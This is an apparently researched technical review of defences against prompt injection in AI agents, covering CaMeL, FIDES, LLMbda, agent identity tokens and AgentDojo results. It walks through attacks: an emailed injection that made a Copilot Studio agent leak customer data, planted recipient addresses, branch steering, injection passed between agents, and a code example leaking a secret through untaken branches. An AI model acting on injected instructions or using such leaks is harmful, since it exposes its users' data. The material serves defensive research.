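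The security company Zenity showed the danger in 2025 with a customer-service agent it had built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The agent started whenever an email reached its mailbox. Zenity emailed it instructions, and it replied with internal customer data, including records from a connected Salesforce system, without any employee opening the email or asking the agent anything.

In a case like this, it is unclear who the principal is, meaning the person or system on whose authority the agent acts. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let a program that starts a transaction on a timer or other trigger act under its own identity. The record is then accurate, because no employee started the run. But a support agent's account usually has to cover every customer, so anyone who can email the agent can try to use that broad access.

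The run could instead use the rights of an employee, such as the person who built the agent or owns the mailbox. That person's permissions may be narrower, but the log will show the name of someone who didn't request the run. This is technically easy with OAuth, because Jones and colleagues allow long-term refresh tokens for work that continues while the user is absent.

The draft by Tulshibagwale and colleagues also lets the program choose which user to impersonate, based on the information it has. If it chooses from a name or account number in the email, the attacker can choose whose permissions apply. The program may state its choice in a token it signed itself, or even in an unsigned object. The token service must authenticate the program and decide whether it may make the request, but the draft does not define the rules for that decision. The finished token has a valid signature whether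 or not the program signed its statement, but it shows only that an approved program chose Alice as the user, which is much weaker evidence than a login by Alice.

Limiting the agent's run to what the sender may see or do would be safer. A verified customer could get the status of her own order, and a stranger could get an acknowledgement. Mail server checks authenticate only a domain, so a company would need another way to recognise individual customers, such as a login to its support site. The limit would also prevent some useful work. An agent that routes support mail may need a list of which employee handles which customer, and no outside sender is entitled to that list. The agent could safely use the list to forward the email, as long as it never included the contents in its reply. Permissions alone cannot enforce this condition, because it depends on where the data goes after the agent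 has read it.

The records proposed so far could also leave out an outsider whose email starts a run. OpenAI would bind a task to the "initiating user or system", and Raut, in an April version of his draft, defined the principal as the human or system entity that initiated the agent's action. A developer could reasonably enter the mail system as the initiator, and the sender would then appear nowhere in the user-to-agent chain. Transaction tokens have a field for the circumstances of a request, and Tulshibagwale and colleagues leave its contents open. A company could put the sender and the email's integrity label there, so that a policy engine could refuse consequential actions in runs that an outsider had started.

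## CaMeL fixes the plan before the agent reads any data

A signed token can show that Alice started a task, but not where her agent found the address it is about to write to. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a Google DeepMind research system that records the origin of every value the agent handles. The model also writes its whole plan before the agent reads any mail or documents, so a stranger's text cannot add a step.

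### The Dual LLM pattern and its gap

The idea of separating planning from reading came from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tool calls and stores the results under names such as `$VAR1`. To summarise an email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch it as `$VAR1`, have the quarantined model summarise `$VAR1` as `$VAR2`, and show `$VAR2` to the user. The privileged model receives only the names of the results, unless a result is an answer that the controller can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

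Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it was complicated to build and made the assistant worse to use. He also warned that an attacker might persuade the user to paste untrusted text into a request.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains another gap that CaMeL's designers found, using their example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the two items, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model does the extracting, and anyone who can write in the notes may be able to make it return a different address. The plan then runs as written and sends the document to the attacker. Requiring a well-formed email address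 wouldn't help, because the attacker's address is well formed too.

The pattern therefore protects the control flow (which tools run and in what order) but not the data flow (the values those tools receive).

### Alice's request as a program

CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python. Suppose Alice asks for a summary of recent mail on the Harbour project and gives her manager's address, maria@example.com. The plan could be:

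```python
mail = search_mail("Harbour project")
summary = quarantined_llm("Summarise these messages", mail)
recipient = "maria@example.com"
send_email(to=recipient, body=summary)
```

The model wrote all four lines before the search ran, so the stranger's email cannot add a fifth line that forwards Alice's top message. It may still distort the summary.

A custom interpreter runs the program and keeps two records for each value, its sources and its permitted readers. If a value *v* is computed from *x₁* to *xₙ*, the records in effect combine like this:

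sources(*v*) = sources(*x₁*) ∪ … ∪ sources(*xₙ*)

readers(*v*) = readers(*x₁*) ∩ … ∩ readers(*xₙ*)

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this policy as a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their records, and returns a decision with a reason. Values from the user are trusted, while a tool's output may be trusted, untrusted or partly trusted. For instance, the description in a calendar entry is trusted only if the user wrote it.

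Willison's example of a policy for sending email is that the recipient must be trusted. Now suppose Alice doesn't know the address and asks the assistant to send the summary to the project lead, whose address is in the mail. The third line becomes:

```python
recipient = quarantined_llm("Find the project lead's address", mail)
```

| | Alice typed the address | The address comes from the mail |
|---|---|---|
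| **Sources of `mail`** | Colleagues and the stranger | Colleagues and the stranger |
| **Sources of `summary`** | Alice's request, colleagues and the stranger | Alice's request, colleagues and the stranger |
| **Sources of `recipient`** | Alice's request | Alice's request, colleagues and the stranger |
| **Is the recipient trusted?** | Yes | No |
| **Verdict on `send_email`** | Allow | Deny, or ask Alice |

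When Alice types the address, CaMeL lets the agent send the summary even though the agent has handled the stranger's email. Biba's low-water mark policy would block this because it keeps one level for the whole run. CaMeL keeps a separate record for each value, so the untrusted summary does not affect the record for the recipient.

CaMeL blocks an address taken from the mail whether the stranger planted a false one or only asked about the project, because the quarantined model read the stranger's email in both cases. It therefore blocks the project lead's real address too. A company could avoid some of these refusals by having the program look people up in a staff directory that the policy treats as trusted.

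A policy can also use the record of who may read the data. For example, it can block any email whose recipient is not already allowed to read everything in it. That rule would stop a leak to an outsider, but it would also stop the summary to Alice's manager, Maria, if she had not received all of the original messages. Someone therefore has to decide whether Alice's explicit request overrides the rule.

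### Results on AgentDojo

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, reprint CaMeL's published GPT-4o results on the AgentDojo benchmark next to their own results for an undefended agent. Two groups have since run CaMeL's code. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, used an adapted version, and Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks.

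| Run | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, GPT-4o | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL, published results, GPT-4o | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |
| CaMeL, run by *SecureClaw* | 29.9% | 31.0% | 0% |
| CaMeL, run by Nikolaou and colleagues | 50.5% | Not tested | Not tested |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL in either set of tests. With GPT-4o, CaMeL's utility was about 30 percentage points lower than the undefended agent's when there were no attacks. Under attack, CaMeL completed slightly more tasks than the undefended agent. The size of the utility loss is uncertain because the other two runs used different set-ups and Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce the published figures.

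Much of the lost utility can come from CaMeL's policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning them on halved CaMeL's utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In the run by Nikolaou and colleagues, the policies blocked at least 17 of the 97 harmless tasks. Several later studies switch the policies off. Their agents still have a fixed plan but no protection against the false address in Bob's meeting notes, so their utility figures leave out the loss that adding this protection would cause.

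A much simpler defence matches CaMeL's attack success rate on this benchmark. Bhagwatkar and colleagues had a model remove suspicious content from each tool's output before the agent read it. With GPT-4o, no attack succeeded and the agent completed 74.1% of harmless tasks. They took this as a sign that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. Their filter has to read the attacker's text, which CaMeL's planner never receives. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on detectors suggest that better wording could get past the filter.

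AgentDojo's standard attacks are even less informative on newer models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran 949 attacks per model on a version of the benchmark for teams of agents. Without a defence, 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1 but none against GPT-5.5. They warn that GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to stronger, adaptive attacks.

CaMeL also uses more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. Its designers report that on AgentDojo it needs 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. The quarantined model can be smaller and cheaper than the planner, because extracting a value is easier than writing a program. Willison adds that the quarantined model could run on the user's own computer, so the planner's provider would never receive the user's mail.

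### Tasks that depend on what the data says

Alice might ask her assistant to read an email from the finance team and follow the instructions in it. The planner can't write a program for this task because the steps are in the email, which it isn't allowed to read. If the planner read the email, it could finish the task, but it could also follow injected instructions.

CaMeL can handle some conditional tasks. If Alice wants to send an invoice when a client accepts and a reminder when he doesn't, the planner can write both branches in advance and let the quarantined model decide which applies. This works when the planner can foresee every outcome. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures on harmless tasks came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. Often, only a tool's result revealed that another action was needed, and the program had no branch for it.

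A fixed program can also keep running after something has gone wrong. In several of their tests, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The program that requested the data used it anyway. An ordinary agent might have noticed the mismatch.

The planner must also write code to parse a tool's output before seeing any of it. Like CaMeL's designers, Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a full description of each tool's output format. They consider this modest work that a company can do once for each set of tools.

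Fixing the plan in advance is harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they normally look at the screen before every click. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, made the planner prepare for what the screen might show. At each step, the program gets a description of the screen, uses a model to check whether an expected condition holds, and only then acts. These plans average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. This version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

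On 109 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the computer, a single plan succeeded 28% of the time. When the planner wrote five plans per task, at least one worked for 57% of tasks. That 57% is an upper bound, because reaching it requires knowing which plan will work. The planner mattered more than the model reading the screen. On another set of tasks, the five-plan success rate stayed between 65% and 68% across three very different screen-reading models.

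Better planners should therefore recover some of the lost utility. On industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered utility by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. A stronger model can anticipate more outcomes and write better code, but it still can't know what an unread email will ask for. If the task is to do what the email asks, Alice would have to read it herself and type the parts she accepts as a second request, which makes them trusted instructions.

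### Leaks through branches and retries

Even when the plan is fixed, an attacker can influence which of its branches the agent follows. In the invoice example, anyone whose text reaches the quarantined model might make it report that the client has accepted. The assistant would then send an invoice that Alice had authorised only on that condition. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and went to the attacker's site. Checking the page's code stopped only some versions of this attack.

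CaMeL can count a condition as one of a call's sources, so that a policy can refuse an email sent because of a private value. Garby and colleagues show that the interpreter doesn't always manage this. The following program, based on their example, is meant to reveal whether a balance is above a limit:

```python
high = True
low = True
if balance > limit:
    low = False
if low:
    high = False
if high:
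    send_email(to="outsider@example.net", body="The balance is high")
```

If the balance is above the limit, `low` becomes false and the interpreter marks it as private. The line `high = False` therefore never runs. Because the interpreter marks a variable only when a line changes it, `high` still looks public, and the email goes out. If the balance is below the limit, no email goes out. Either way, the outsider learns whether the balance is above the limit without receiving any value marked as private.

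An injected email couldn't make CaMeL's planner write this program, because the planner doesn't read the email. The flaw matters if a planner happens to write similar code, or if a user pastes an attacker's text into the request. So CaMeL's protection depends partly on what programs the planner tends to write.

The other leak that Garby and colleagues describe comes from retries. Ordinary code outside the interpreter can run the agent again after a failure, and whether a policy blocked the first attempt may depend on private data. One refusal reveals very little, but the outer code does not track this information, so repeated attempts could reveal a whole secret one bit at a time. This is called a side channel because the information gets out through the system's behaviour rather than through a value it sends.

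### Writing policies and approving exceptions

CaMeL's designers acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain the policies. Each policy can be short. The one for changing a password, which Nikolaou and colleagues reproduce, allows the call only if the new password came from the user. But AgentDojo's four small simulated workplaces needed 28 policies for tools that change something, and rules for labelling the output of 46 other tools. A company with hundreds of tools would have to write many more and revisit them whenever a tool changed.

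Too many exceptions are also a problem. If the policy requires Alice to approve every address found in the mail, she may soon do so without looking. The designers call this user fatigue, and Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. Approval also works poorly when the dialog box shows only the address, because Alice needs to see that it came from an email, and preferably whose email it was.

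### Checking plans in advance and dividing them between agents

Because the plan exists before anything runs, other software can inspect it. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT, which maps the plan's possible paths and checks them against rules that cover the whole run. One rule requires human approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT gives the planner an example of the violation and asks for a new plan before any tool runs.

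In tests, CaMeLoT caught all seven deliberately unsafe plans for a security team's agent, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This gap is expected, because the tests used rules that CaMeL's checks on single calls cannot express. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies. It leaves the remaining checks to CaMeL because some facts, such as who can read a file during the run, are unknown beforehand. Its cautious treatment of loops can also make it reject a safe plan.

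Peters-Gill and colleagues tested systems in which one agent hands out work to others. Their coordinating agent had to fetch job applicants' details from a database and have a second agent send a summary to Julie on Slack. The database contained an injection. Both agents ran CaMeL, and the coordinator's own plan was unaffected. However, its program put the summary into the message it sent to the second agent:

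```python
notification_agent(f"Send this summary to Julie via Slack: {summary}")
```

The second agent treated that whole message as a request from its user. Its planner read the injected text and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The coordinator had recorded the summary as untrusted, but the second agent did not receive that record.

The proposed repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each call between agents into a message that contains only trusted instructions and a separate set of variables that carries everything that came from tools, along with its records. The interpreter blocks any message that depends on a tool's output. In the AgentDojo-based tests, separate CaMeL agents let through 0.2% of attacks on average, all by this route, and multi-CaMeL let through none. It reduced utility on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 percentage points. Multi-CaMeL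 uses CaMeL's interpreter, so it also has the flaw with branches that don't run.

Garby and colleagues instead designed a new programming language that tracks labels through every operation, and its guarantees have a machine-checked proof. With the language's checks on, their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

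### Use in products

Some software outside research also tracks the sources of individual values. Agent Tool Protocol's *Provenance Tracking* documents software from monday.com, a maker of work-management tools, that does this for programs written by agents. Each result from an API, the interface through which a program calls a service, carries a hidden record of where it came from, and anything computed from the result inherits that record. A developer can require the arguments of a payment to come from the user, and the software then blocks an amount suggested by a model.

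This resembles the part of CaMeL that protects arguments. The documentation does not describe the other part, a planner that must finish the program before any untrusted data arrives. Tracking is off by default, and Agent Tool Protocol reports a performance overhead of 10–20% for enforcing policies.

The software deletes its records of where data came from after each run. Suppose an agent runs one program to read Alice's mail, sees the stranger's address in the result, and copies that address into a second program. Unless something else preserves the record, nothing in the second program shows that the address came from the mail. CaMeL avoids this problem because a single program covers the whole task and the planner never sees the result.

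Agent Tool Protocol is a toolkit for developers. Its documentation doesn't mention CaMeL or name any product that uses the tracking, so it doesn't disprove the narrower claim that no mainstream agent product runs CaMeL itself. That claim is hard to verify because companies don't always publish how their agents work. CaMeL's code is public. Shumailov, one of its designers, now works at AI Sequrity Company and helped write the studies of computer use and of teams of agents. These facts suggest commercial interest, but they aren't evidence of a product in wide use.

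## FIDES labels everything the agent reads

CaMeL's planner has to write its whole program before it sees any data, so it can't react to what an email says. FIDES, a research system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets its planner choose one tool call at a time, after seeing at least part of the previous result. FIDES labels everything the agent reads, combines the labels during the run and checks them before each tool call.

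### Labels and how they combine

A FIDES label has two parts, one for integrity and one for confidentiality. In the simplest version, each part has two values:

- **Integrity:** trusted (T) or untrusted (U), with T ⊑ U
- **Confidentiality:** public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high), with L ⊑ H

The sign ⊑ means that the label on the right is at least as restrictive as the one on the left. Data can move to a more restrictive label, but it needs an explicit exception to move the other way. The labels form a lattice, which here means that any two of them have a join, written ⊔. The join is the least restrictive label that covers both. If an agent combines a trusted, secret company plan with a public web page that anyone can edit, the result is untrusted and secret:

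(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H)

The integrity part follows Biba's rule. *SPA* (2026) traces the confidentiality part to the Bell–LaPadula model, under which sensitive data must not reach anyone not authorised to receive it.

"Secret" is too crude for company mail, where each message has its own recipients. FIDES can instead label data with the set of people who may read it. As with CaMeL's permitted readers, the join of two such labels is the intersection of the sets. Suppose Ben writes to Alice and her manager, Maria, while Chloe writes to Alice and Ben. If the readers of an email are its sender and recipients, a summary of both emails has this label:

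{Alice, Ben, Maria} ⊔ {Alice, Ben, Chloe} = {Alice, Ben}

Maria can't receive the summary without an exception, because she had no right to read Chloe's email.

The context label is the join of the labels on all the messages in the context. The system message and the user's request usually start as trusted and public. Whatever the model writes gets the context label. A tool's result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and the stored data the tool read. A tool can also label each field separately, so an email's timestamp may be trusted while its body is not.

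### Two rules for tool calls

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The trusted-action rule allows a consequential call only if neither the decision to make it nor any of its arguments depends on untrusted data:

label(call) ⊔ label(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(aₙ) = (T, any)

The permitted-readers rule allows a call that sends data only if everyone who would receive the data may read it:

recipients ⊆ readers(data)

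A company can choose for each tool whether a call must satisfy one particular rule, either rule or both. If all the project mail comes from trusted colleagues, the trusted-action rule lets Alice send Maria the summary, even though Maria isn't allowed to read Chloe's email. No attacker could have influenced the call, so FIDES treats the sharing as intended by Alice. This is called robust declassification. It is one answer to whether Alice's explicit request should override the limit on readers, a question that arose with CaMeL. A company that disagrees can require both rules, which stops the summary from going to Maria.

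### One untrusted email blocks a basic planner

A basic planner puts every tool result into the context. Suppose Alice asks for the summary and the search returns emails from Ben, Chloe and a stranger. Even if the company trusts mail from colleagues, the stranger's email is untrusted, so the join of the three labels is untrusted. The model's next call carries that label, and the trusted-action rule blocks it.

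Under this rule, the agent can't make payments, delete messages or change the calendar for the rest of the run, and the same would be true if the stranger's email had contained only a polite question. The permitted-readers rule might still let some messages through, but the set of readers has shrunk too. The stranger wrote only to Alice, so the join of {Alice, Ben} and {Alice, stranger} is {Alice}, and the summary can go only to her.

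Biba's low-water mark policy had the same problem, which is now known as label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in teams of agents, without running a language model, to test whether rearranging the agents could prevent it. Direct links between agents helped, because an agent that relays labelled data takes on its label. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped. But labels still spread even when every pair of agents that needed to communicate had a direct link. They conclude that such systems also need a controlled way to relax labels.

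A system could also work out which messages influenced a response and regenerate it from those alone, which can give the response a less restrictive label. Costa and colleagues leave this out for simplicity. FIDES instead keeps untrusted text away from the planner.

### Hiding text in variables

Before FIDES adds a tool result to the context, it compares the label on each field with the context label. If a field would make the context label more restrictive, FIDES stores the field in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner might therefore receive an email's timestamp but only variable names in place of its subject and body.

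A planner can often work with text it hasn't seen. Alice's request becomes three calls:

```
read_emails(project="Harbour")                      → #mail
query_llm("Summarise these messages", #mail)        → #summary
send_email(to="maria@example.com", body=#summary)
```

The second call goes to a quarantined model without tools, as in the Dual LLM pattern. The model's answer goes into another variable, and the application inserts the text only when it runs the third call. The planner never reads the stranger's email, so the decision to send the summary and the choice of recipient are trusted. The body is untrusted, so the trusted-action rule above would still block the call. To let the summary through, the policy has to require trust only for the call and the recipient.

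FIDES also gives the planner a tool for inspecting a variable. Inspecting it puts the hidden text into the context and changes the context label, so the agent usually loses access to consequential tools. CaMeL's planner can't inspect variables this way.

The planner can avoid inspecting a whole email by limiting what the quarantined model may answer. It supplies a schema, such as "yes or no" or a list of options, and software called constrained decoding prevents the model from generating anything else. FIDES records the type of the answer in its label and orders types by how much information they can carry:

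yes/no ⊑ fixed list of options ⊑ free text

A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among four options at most two. Free text has no fixed limit. A policy can use the type of an untrusted answer to determine whether the answer is harmless enough to accept.

### A meeting request, step by step

Costa and colleagues work through one task in which the agent reads the user's top three emails and creates a calendar event if any of them contains a meeting request. The planner can't choose its actions without learning something from the emails. Suppose one of Alice's emails contains a request to meet on Friday at 3 p.m.

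| Step | Tool call | What the planner learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read three emails | That the emails are in a variable |
| 2 | Ask the quarantined model whether there is a meeting request, with only yes or no allowed | That the answer is in a variable |
| 3 | Inspect the answer | "Yes" |
| 4 | Ask the quarantined model for the date, time and participants in a set format | That the details are in a variable |
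| 5 | Create the event from those details | That the call succeeded |

If the answer at step 3 is "no", the planner stops. A basic planner could try the same task by reading the emails directly, but the policy would then block the calendar call.

After step 3, the context contains one untrusted bit, so a strict policy would block step 5. FIDES lets a company write a policy that accepts untrusted yes-or-no answers, which is a form of endorsement. The reasoning is that an attacker can't fit instructions into a single bit. The same method works with a list of possible tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email.

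The schema keeps the answer short but doesn't ensure that it's true. *APPA* (2026), which presents another system for controlling agents' information flow, separates limiting an answer to a closed set from trusting it, which someone has to decide to do explicitly. Here the decision is easy to defend, because anyone may ask Alice for a meeting. It would be reckless if the question were whether a supplier had delivered the goods and the next step were to pay him, because one false bit would be enough to cause the loss. Ten yes-or-no answers can also select among 1,024 sequences of actions, so a careful policy would limit the number of answers as well as their type.

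In step 5, the event's details come from the email and are still untrusted, so the full trusted-action rule would block the call. The task works only if the policy makes a second concession and ignores the labels on those details. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) uses nearly the same task to illustrate what it calls the field's deepest open problem, which is that nobody has a principled account of which tasks of this kind an agent can do securely.

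### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with 36 attacker goals. They used an attack that names the tools needed for the attacker's goal, and they averaged the results over five runs. The tested policies were looser than the full rules:

- Payments, password changes and most other changes required a trusted call.
- Emails, chat messages and new calendar events required either a trusted call or permitted readers and no untrusted link in the message.
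- Adding participants to an existing event required both a trusted call and permitted readers.

For the trusted-call test, all three policies checked only the decision to make the call and ignored the labels on its arguments. The tested version also left out constrained decoding, since most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it. The results therefore don't show how well endorsing yes-or-no answers works.

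These are the numbers of successful injections with GPT-4o, after Costa and colleagues had reviewed the benchmark's verdicts by hand:

| Planner | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 |
| Variables only, no quarantined model | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

Without policy checks, FIDES let 21 injections through because nothing stopped the planner from inspecting hidden text and then carrying on as before. The simple defence of choosing the tools in advance did about as well, letting 20 through. With checks on, even the basic planner let none through. So the policy checks provide the security, and the variables are there to preserve useful work.

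AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks on. Costa and colleagues reviewed the results by hand and, across all the planners, discounted attacks that the policy had blocked but the benchmark still counted, attacks that only changed the agent's text, and actions that the policy deliberately allowed, such as creating a calendar event without participants. The zeros therefore mean that no attack broke the chosen policies, though attackers may still have got some of what they wanted.

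The next table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Model and planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | | | | |
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| **o1** | | | | |
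| Basic, no checks | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| Basic, with checks | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| FIDES, no checks | 77.5% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 79.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise the comparison between FIDES and the basic planner when both have checks on. On average, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1. Compared with the unprotected basic planner, however, FIDES with checks on had lower utility. Averaged over the four environments, utility fell from about 84% to 50% with GPT-4o, and from 84% to 61% with o1. Attacks hardly changed FIDES's average with GPT-4o, while the unprotected planner's average fell to 72%.

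The exception is travel, where FIDES gains little from hiding text. Many travel tasks use tools that may run in an untrusted context as long as they don't leak data, so the basic planner loses little when the checks are on. GPT-4o also often misused the variables on these tasks, confusing their names or failing to pass the quarantined model's answers on to the next call. o1 did much better.

Better models can recover only part of the lost utility. Costa and colleagues classify 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks as requiring the planner to choose its actions after reading the data. Many banking tasks, for instance, tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Without all such tasks, FIDES should complete at most about 56% in banking and 57% in Slack, and o1 was already close to both limits. Workspace and travel have far fewer such tasks, so a stronger planner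 has more room to improve there.

FIDES can also use many tokens, because it queries the planner again after every step, with the whole history, and each question to the quarantined model adds another step. When Foerster and colleagues adapted FIDES for their computer-use tests, its utility was comparable to CaMeL's, but its token overhead was 29.6 times, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL. Costa and colleagues had not tried to make their own version efficient.

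### Labels based on the benchmark's attacks

AgentDojo doesn't come with integrity labels, so Costa and colleagues added them. They labelled a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. If any attack used the body of an email, for example, they marked the bodies of all emails untrusted.

This tests enforcement in isolation, but it assumes that whoever writes the labels already knows where every attack will appear. The policies cut successful injections from 152 to zero, which shows that they work when no attack is in a field marked as trusted. The test doesn't measure how often a company would label its own data correctly.

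In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change her password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were labeled untrusted and hidden from the planner, but the amounts were labeled trusted and left visible. The planner read a large amount, classified it as suspicious and changed the password without inspecting anything untrusted. Costa and colleagues count this as correct under the policy. Outside the benchmark, however, a stranger who sends Alice money chooses the amount, so with these labels he could cause a password change.

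The labels could also make FIDES look less useful than it would be in practice. In one workspace task, the agent failed to find a password-reset link in the mailbox because every email body had the same label, whether or not the sender was trusted. A company that authenticates senders could label mail from its own systems as trusted, and the agent could then find the link.

### Asking the user to approve data

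In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), six of whom also worked on FIDES, object to the usual way of measuring utility. They point out that many real agents already ask the user to approve every consequential action, so an unprotected agent that acts freely is the wrong comparison. They therefore counted approvals as well as completed tasks. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, an agent that asked about every consequential call needed 48.2 approvals on average over the tasks it completed. Adding labels and checks to that agent reduced the number to 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8. Without any approvals, FIDES completed 50.1% of the tasks, compared with 24.3% for the agent that always had to ask.

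They also built Prudentia, an extension of FIDES whose planner has access to the labels and policies. Without this information, a FIDES planner may inspect a variable and lose the tool it needs next. Prudentia's planner must justify any inspection and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. It completed 59.1% of the tasks without approvals. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES and completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% compared with 75.7%.

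Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data rather than approve each action. If Alice wants the agent to carry out ten tasks listed in an email, she can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. But the endorsed text enters the context as trusted, so an instruction that Alice overlooked could lead to any number of later actions. Kolluri and colleagues measured approvals without attacks and assumed that a user would stop a call caused by an injection. They leave the design of the approval screen to future work and suggest that it show where the data came from.

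### Explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues prove that their labelling method can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. It concerns the direct movement of secret data into places that an outsider can see. Take a fixed sequence of tool calls, and let *g* be the change that those calls make to the stored data. Let *d₁* and *d₂* be two starting states that differ only in their secrets, and write *d₁* ≈ *d₂* because they look the same to the outsider. Explicit secrecy requires the following:

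if *d₁* ≈ *d₂*, then *g*(*d₁*) ≈ *g*(*d₂*)

Explicit secrecy requires that if the agent makes the same calls, changing the secrets doesn't change anything an outsider can see. It doesn't cover secrets that change which calls the agent makes. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to read a confidential letter and cancel Friday's team lunch if the letter confirms a merger. The cancellation contains no text from the letter, so explicit secrecy holds, but a colleague who knows about the instruction can still learn of the merger from the cancellation. The property also leaves out side channels such as timing, and the proof assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input.

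Untrusted data can influence the choice of action in a similar way. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. The planner sees a list of messages for each channel, with their contents hidden, and adds her to the channel whose list is empty. It never reads any untrusted text, so FIDES treats the call as trusted. But anyone who can post in the channels can change the number of messages and therefore the result. This hardly matters for a Slack channel, but it would if the length of a list decided who received a payment.

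Chinaei (2026) argues in *Causality Laundering* that refusals can also reveal information, because an agent can infer something from a blocked call and pass it on in a later call that ordinary label tracking treats as harmless.

### Noninterference in the LLMbda calculus

Noninterference is a stronger property that covers influence through the choice of action as well as direct copying. Costa and colleagues considered it too restrictive for FIDES because, after any call that might read a secret, the agent could make almost no call with a publicly visible effect.

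In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a form of noninterference for LLMbda, their programming language for agents. When a program reaches an "if", LLMbda adds the condition's label to everything that happens in the chosen branch. In the merger example, the cancellation would be labeled secret because the decision to cancel depended on a secret, so a policy could block it from appearing on a public calendar.

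Their theorem compares two runs whose inputs look the same to an observer. Because language models produce varying output, it compares the probabilities of the outcomes that the observer can see. If both programs always finish, those probabilities must be identical. If some runs don't finish, for example because a policy stops them, the probabilities may differ by a limited amount:

distance ≤ (*p₁* + *p₂*) / 2

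Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the probabilities that each program doesn't finish, and the distance is half the sum of the differences between the outcome probabilities. If one program fails to finish 10% of the time and the other 20%, the distance between their visible outcomes is at most 15 percentage points. The observer may learn something from whether a run finishes, but the theorem limits how much.

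The theorem applies to every program in the language, including code the model writes during a run, whereas the proof for FIDES covers one agent loop. LLMbda avoids some of the restrictions that worried Costa and colleagues by letting a program handle sensitive data in a separate conversation, so the data's label doesn't spread to the main one.

It still needs exceptions, so Garby and colleagues let the planner endorse untrusted data in the code it writes, before it has read any of that data. A second theorem shows that endorsement weakens only integrity protection and can't expose secrets. In the AgentDojo banking tests with Qwen3.7-plus, removing endorsement reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 75% to 62.5%. The two attacks that succeeded against their agent both relied on endorsement. The user had asked the agent to carry out the payment request in a file, and the attacker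 had replaced that request.

### Altered content in permitted actions

Both systems followed their own rules in cases like that payment. The user asked for a payment based on the file, the agent made one, and the attacker controlled what the file said. Garby and colleagues regard this as a limit of information-flow defences, because only a judgement about the content could distinguish the false request from a real one. Without endorsement, their system blocks the attack but also blocks payment of a genuine bill.

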